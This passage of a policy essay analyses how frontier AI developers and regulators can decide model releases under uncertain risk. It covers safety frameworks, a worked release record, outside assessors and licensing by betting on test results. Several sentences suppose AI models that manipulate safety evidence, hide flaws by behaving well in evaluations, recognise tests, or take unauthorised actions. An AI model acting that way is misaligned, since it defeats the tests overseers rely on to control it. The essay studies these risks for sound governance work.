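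Gan chose the contest sensitivity in the racing model so that the laboratories would put half their computing power into capability research, which is the assumed full-speed path. The model therefore does not predict that competition produces an 18-month race. The benefit of the common rule also depends on how dangerous full speed is. If full speed carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

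Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race. If the audits led every laboratory to put 25% of its computing power into safety, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, although the laboratories would also race harder. The model does not measure how well the audits would work.

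Publishing every capability finding immediately would slow the laboratories to the pace they would keep under a common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the hazard its research added. Delayed or incomplete publication would bring back part of the race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would receive the findings too.

The racing model uses known probabilities and a known productivity of safety research, so it does not show which limit would be robust if rivals reacted and the danger was also ambiguous. It also assumes that somebody can bind every competitor. The common rule with a 6% risk delays development by 51 months, more than four times the year that the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could spare without an agreement with China.

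## Writing a robust rule into a safety framework

A common speed limit requires someone with authority over every laboratory, but a developer can change its own release decisions by rewriting its safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the frameworks of twelve developers and finds many commitments too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or check whether it kept its word. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median score.

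### How current frameworks handle doubt

The European Union's Code of Practice gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet some of their duties under the AI Act. Under Measure 3.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the Code estimate the probability and severity of each "systemic" risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control. They can give a probability distribution, a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage, or a word such as "moderate".

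Under Measure 4.1, signatories define tiers of risk by measurable capabilities, and they must leave a safety margin when judging whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything it can do, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and safeguards that people get around. Signatories may go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable.

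The Code therefore relies on a margin but does not set its size. Suppose the developer in the release example multiplies its estimate of 0.0003 by a fixed factor and treats the result as the true probability. It releases fully if the factor is below about 1.5, releases in stages if the factor is between 1.5 and 20, and holds if it is above 20. This is a maxmin rule whose upper limit is the estimate times the factor. The experts' upper limit is 33 times the estimate, so even a tenfold margin would exclude accounts that they consider plausible.

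The Code also has a recital on the precautionary principle, for risks that scientific data do not yet allow anyone to assess fully. Its only stated consequence is that developers should extrapolate trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. This can add risks to a developer's list, but it does not determine how the developer should respond to them.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, states its standard of evidence in words. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety, for instance that a model will not make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. In practice this standard is close to a worst-case rule, because one credible account of how the model could help such a group defeats the argument until the developer answers it. For AI that can automate most AI research, the recommended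 analysis also covers whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence, which is a concern about misspecification.

Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations if its rivals do not. For its own decisions, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which analyses the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally make the final decision. Weighing risks against benefits resembles an expected-payoff calculation, but the policy does not require numbers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) concludes that the policy depends on trust, because it relies on flexible arguments and Anthropic can change it at any time.

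The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is mixed, as in the "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the company sought better evidence from a long laboratory trial, but that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A developer that requires a strong argument for safety would restrict a model in this position, while one that requires a strong argument for danger would release it.

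OpenAI and Google DeepMind organise their policies around capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluator METR, describes the usual pattern. Developers test whether a model is approaching a dangerous capability, and if it is, they protect the weights better and add safeguards. OpenAI followed this pattern with GPT-6 Astra. These thresholds are based on what a model can do, not on how likely a catastrophe is. A developer that compares one test score with a threshold treats the score as exact, like a point estimate. Acting while the model is still approaching the threshold leaves a margin for error.

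The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on 3 December 2026. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek compares each model with existing models to place it in one of three tiers for each area of risk.

| Where the model stands | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest open-weight reference model | The standard assessment |
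| At or above that model, but below the frontier reference models | Analysis of how close the risk is to a "red line", strict safeguards, tests without external safeguards, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| At or above the frontier reference models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin |

DeepSeek also records how likely and how severe each harm is, how uncertain it is about both, and where the uncertainty comes from. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that for every model it plans to publish, DeepSeek runs tests without the safeguards on its own servers, because users who download the weights do not get those safeguards. This is a worst-case assumption about the safeguards. DeepSeek also requires a margin in the top tier.

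The bottom tier uses the strongest existing open model as its standard, rather than a worst-case rule or a margin, so the standard loosens whenever any company publishes a more dangerous open model. If the existing model had a *p* of 0.02, a new one with a *p* of 0.01 could fall into the bottom tier, although a maxmin developer would hold it back. The comparison is reasonable if the new model adds little to an existing danger, but not if the two models could cause catastrophes in different ways. 程 points out that the size of the top tier's margin is also an open question.

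### A procedure for release decisions

A developer could make its decisions easier to predict and check by following these steps:

1. List the options, including holding the model, and state how the company will use the model internally under each.
2. Write a rule for which probability models enter the ambiguity set, and name the people who will apply it.
3. Calculate the lowest and highest expected payoff of each option over the set.
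4. Publish the switch points, where the preferred option changes.
5. Fix the decision rule, and any parameter it needs.
6. State which evidence would narrow or widen the set, and by how much.

Before it sees the final test results, the developer should fix how it will define the set, which decision rule it will use and how it will respond to new evidence, so that it cannot tailor these choices to the release it wants.

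A developer could put its switch points and its list of relevant evidence in a report that the EU Code already requires. Signatories write this report for the EU's AI Office before placing a model on the market. In it, they must justify the decision, give details of the safety margin, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. They must update the report if one of those conditions occurs.

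### A release record for the example

The record below applies the procedure to the release example. The reviewers and their votes are as illustrative as the payoffs.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Options | Full release, staged release, or hold with restricted internal use |
| Payoffs without and with the flaw | Full release: 1 and −999. Staged release: 0.6 and −99.4. Hold: 0 and 0 |
| Rule for the set | Include every causal account that at least two of five outside reviewers find consistent with the evidence |
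| Range for *p* | 0.0001 to 0.01, with a point estimate of 0.0003 |
| Accounts left out | One account with *p* = 0.05, which one reviewer accepted |
| Range of expected payoffs | Full release: −9.00 to 0.90. Staged release: −0.40 to 0.59. Hold: 0 |
| Switch points for the top of the range | Full to staged release at 0.00044, and staged release to hold at 0.006 |
| Switch point for the cost of holding | Staged release replaces holding if holding could cause a loss above 0.4 that staged release would avoid |
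| Decision rule | Maxmin, which needs no parameter |
| Decision before the evaluation | Hold |
| Evidence that would lower the range | One pass on an evaluation that flags 80% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones allows staged release. Three independent passes allow full release |
| Evidence that would raise the range or cancel a pass | A flag, a higher account that two reviewers accept, or signs that the evaluation catches fewer than 46% of flawed models |
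| Choice under other rules | Point estimate: full release. Minimax regret: staged release |

Excluding the account with *p* = 0.05 can change the decision. If the model passes the evaluation, the top of the range falls from 0.01 to 0.0022 and the developer releases in stages. With that account included, the top would have fallen only to about 0.012, and the developer would still hold. Including any account above about 0.026 would have the same effect. A critic of the release therefore knows which exclusion to challenge, and how far above the recorded range an account must be to change the decision.

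The last row shows that the decision depends on the rule as well as the evidence. If the point estimate is right, a developer that holds gives up an expected payoff of 0.70, and it must state this loss in the record. A developer that prefers minimax regret could use the same record with that rule instead, provided it chose the rule in advance.

### Payoffs and the penalty parameter

The payoffs are probably the hardest entry to defend. There is no agreed way to put deaths, lasting loss of control, medical progress and cheaper software on one scale. A developer can also change the decision by exaggerating the benefits. If it claimed that staged release was worth 1.2 instead of 0.6 when the flaw is absent, the worst case would rise from −0.4 to about 0.19. The developer would then release in stages before running the evaluation.

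It helps to publish how wrong the payoff estimates could be without changing the decision. After a pass, the developer releases in stages unless the ratio of catastrophic damage to benefits is more than about 2.7 times what it assumed. People who disagree about the value of a new drug or a life saved may still agree on whether the ratio could be that far off. The EU Code's test of acceptable risk does not call for weighing benefits, but signatories still need some reason for calling a given risk acceptable, and that reason may include an unstated view of the benefits.

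A developer that used the penalty form of robust control would also have to choose θ, which has no everyday meaning. It could explain θ by how much extra weight it gives to large losses. When the flaw is unlikely, robust control treats a loss of *L* roughly as if it were

θ × [ exp(L/θ) − 1 ]

| θ | A loss of 100 counts as about |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 105 |
| 100 | 172 |
| 50 | 319 |
| 22 | 2,050 |

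A board can discuss whether a loss of 100 should count as 172 or 319 even if none of its members knows what relative entropy is. It may not have to settle on one answer, because with a reference *p* of 0.0003 the developer releases in stages at every θ between about 22 and 1,460. The board then only has to decide whether its θ lies in that range.

The right θ also depends on the units of the payoffs. A regulator could deal with this by stating θ as a share of the loss from one specified catastrophe. Suppose it requires a θ equal to a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe after full release, which is about 100 in the example. If a company measures all its payoffs in units half as large, the payoff numbers and θ both double, so its choice stays the same. Companies would still have to agree on how the harm from that catastrophe compares with the benefits of a release.

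### The incentive to narrow the set

A developer that lowers the top of its range from 0.01 to 0.0059 can release in stages instead of holding. It then earns revenue from the model, while other people would suffer most of the damage from a catastrophe. It can narrow the range without stating anything false, for example by leaving out an inconvenient account, choosing a lower confidence level, or putting off research that might reveal a new route to harm. A developer with a point estimate has a similar incentive to choose a low number, but under maxmin, removing the highest account can be enough to change the decision.

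Outside assessors can reduce this problem if the developer has little influence over them. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results itself. DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings, and it agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on them. A developer can still choose an assessor that it expects to be lenient, and an assessor may hope for more work.

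Anthropic requires outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to have no financial interest in the company, and excludes teams whose income comes entirely from Anthropic and similar companies. According to Anthropic's record of changes, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review and approve the choice of reviewers since April 2026. Otherwise, the policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers have 30 days to comment on a report that the company's leaders have already approved, so they can criticise the company's view of the risk but not set it.

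Under the procedure above, assessors would set the range before the decision, which gives them far more power. People will blame an assessor who misses a catastrophe, but hardly anyone will notice the benefits lost when an assessor is too cautious. Assessors may therefore make the range so wide that the developer always holds. Having them also estimate the losses from holding would at least make them consider both mistakes.

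A framework could also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to exclude a probability model. Any causal account from a qualified assessor would enter the set, and the developer could remove it only with evidence of a kind agreed in advance. For example, the developer might have to pass a test that it would fail at least 95% of the time if the account were true.

This is stricter than the two-of-five rule, and it can block a worthwhile release. It would keep the account with *p* = 0.05 in the set, so the developer would hold even after a pass. Holding would give up about 0.59 if the point estimate was right, and avoid an expected loss of about 0.56 if that account was right. A Bayesian choosing between the two would hold only if that account had slightly more than an even chance of being right.

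Some accounts are also hard to test. No evaluation can rule out an account in which a flawed model behaves perfectly in every evaluation, so that account would block every later release too. Excluding all such accounts would be reckless, because a model may hide its flaws. A reasonable compromise is to keep the burden of proof on the developer when a test exists, and to let a majority of outside reviewers decide when none does.

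### Which rules a regulator can enforce

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out which requirements a regulator can enforce through incentives when it sees only test results and developers know much more about their models than it does.

In their model, a developer pays a fee *C* to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence caps the developer's earnings at a level that depends on how its AI model performs in tests. The regulator wants to keep out every developer that breaks the requirement, so no licence should let such a developer expect more than *C*. The regulator also wants every developer that meets the requirement to find at least one licence worth more than *C*.

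Singh and colleagues prove that the regulator can achieve both goals exactly when the forbidden distributions of test results form a closed, convex set, called a credal set. Gilboa and Schmeidler's ambiguity set is also a credal set, but Singh and colleagues' set contains the distributions that the regulator forbids.

The set must be convex because developers can mix their models. Suppose a developer has two models that both break the requirement, and it sends each request to one of them at random. The expected value of any licence for this mixture is an average of its values for the two models. If the licence keeps out both models, neither value is above *C*, so the average cannot be above *C* either. The regulator therefore cannot offer a licence that keeps out both models but attracts the mixture, which it would need to do if the requirement treated the mixture as compliant.

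Checklists often allow a mixture of two failing models to pass. Suppose a regulator requires a model to give dangerous help with cyberattacks on fewer than 1% of test prompts, and with biological weapons on fewer than 1%. One model gives dangerous cyber help on 1.8% of prompts and no biological help, while another gives dangerous biological help on 1.8% and no cyber help. Both fail, but an equal mixture of the two gives each kind of help on 0.9% of prompts and passes.

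The regulator can close this gap by also forbidding every mixture of forbidden results. In this example, the two rates would then have to add up to less than 1%. The stricter rule excludes some models that met the original checklist, such as one that gives each kind of help on 0.7% of prompts.

Singh and colleagues simulated a regulator that forbade three patterns of results. A developer that mixed the three equally got a licence from a regulator that tested for each pattern separately, but not from one that tested for all possible mixtures.

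Worst-case requirements can fail in the same way, since a model that must do well on the worst of several measures fails if it does badly on any of them. Limits on an average, such as average harm per task, are enforceable. The release record avoids this problem because its decision depends only on whether *p* is above a limit. A framework with separate limits for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks might not. Signatories of the EU Code judge the overall risk as well as each separate one, so they could add a combined limit.

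### Testing by betting

One way to build such licences is testing by betting, in which a developer stakes its entry fee on its own compliance. Suppose a model may take unauthorised actions on fewer than 1% of tasks. A task scores *h* = 1 if the model stays within its instructions and *h* = 0 if it does not, so the average score has to be above τ = 0.99. The licence starts at *C*, and after each task the regulator multiplies it by

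1 + λ(h − τ)

The developer chooses the stake λ before each task, within a limit that keeps the licence's value from becoming negative. The regulator also caps that value. If λ is 0.5, a clean task raises the value by 0.5%, and an unauthorised action cuts it by almost half.

If the true rate of unauthorised actions is 1% or more, the average multiplier is at most 1 whatever stake the developer chooses. The developer therefore cannot expect to earn back more than its fee, and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever increasing the licence to 20 times the fee. A model with a rate of 0.2% would typically reach that level after about 830 tasks. The regulator does not need to know the true rate, because a developer that knows its model is compliant has a reason to bet that it is.

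A developer could also bet the maximum. It would then need 299 clean tasks to reach 20 times the fee, and one unauthorised action would reduce the licence to zero. This is the same as the ordinary requirement of 299 clean trials at 95% confidence. Betting is more flexible because a developer that expects an occasional failure can stake less and run more tests.

The method could also check an important assumption in the release record, that the evaluation catches more than 46% of flawed models. Testers could train the flaw into a series of models, and the developer could bet on the evaluation catching each one. If the true rate is 80% and λ is 1, the stake would typically grow 20-fold after about 14 models. The result would apply to natural flaws only if the evaluation detects them about as well.

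Singh and colleagues tested a related form of licence on image classifiers that identify birds. A classifier that often relied on the background scenery failed to earn back its fee of 15, while a classifier trained to rely on it less reached the cap of 250. These classifiers are much simpler than frontier AI models, and the regulator could test them as often as it liked.

The theory also assumes that developers maximise expected profit and that one developer's results do not affect another's, so it leaves out races. It relies on incentives and does not physically prevent a release. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them could get a good licence while still being dangerous. Betting also requires repeated trials, so a regulator could use it to assess common failures or the quality of evaluations, but not to establish that *p* is below 0.006 for one particular model.

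### Simpler checks

A developer may not need the whole procedure. In the release example, a maxmin developer only has to compare the upper bound of its range for *p* with two thresholds. It could write the rule as "release in stages if the upper bound on *p* is below 0.006, and fully if it is below 0.00044". This resembles checking an upper confidence bound against a limit, except that the bound comes from reviewed causal accounts because the developer has too few comparable releases to calculate it from data.

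A fixed safety factor is even simpler. The table shows the value of *p* the developer would use under each check, with the evaluation from the release record.

| Check | Before the evaluation | After a pass | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.0003: full release | 0.00007: full release | 0.0024: staged release |
| Ten times the point estimate | 0.003: staged release | 0.0007: staged release | 0.024: hold |
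| Top of the range | 0.01: hold | 0.0022: staged release | 0.075: hold |

The tenfold factor gives the same choices as the range once the results are known. It is easier to explain, and the developer cannot change it by leaving out an account. But the factor would stay at ten even if the experts came to agree within a factor of two or disagreed by a factor of a thousand. The developer also still has an incentive to lower the point estimate.

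A fixed limit on the upper bound of *p* can lead to the wrong decision when the limit should change. If holding could cause a loss of up to 0.5 that staged release would avoid, the switch point rises from 0.006 to 0.011. With an upper bound of 0.01, a developer that recalculates the switch point releases in stages, while a developer using the old limit holds. An upper bound on *p* can also mislead a developer about options that do worst when the flaw is unlikely, such as the repair tool.

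A framework could therefore use the simple check for most releases and require the full record in harder cases, such as when holding could do serious harm or when the upper bound is within a factor of two of a switch point. In the example, the developer would need the full record before the evaluation, when the upper bound is 0.01 and the nearest switch point is 0.006. After a pass, the bound is 0.0022, which is far enough from both switch points for the simple check. Outside reviewers should decide which case applies, because a developer that sets its own upper bound could also avoid the full record by setting the bound low enough.
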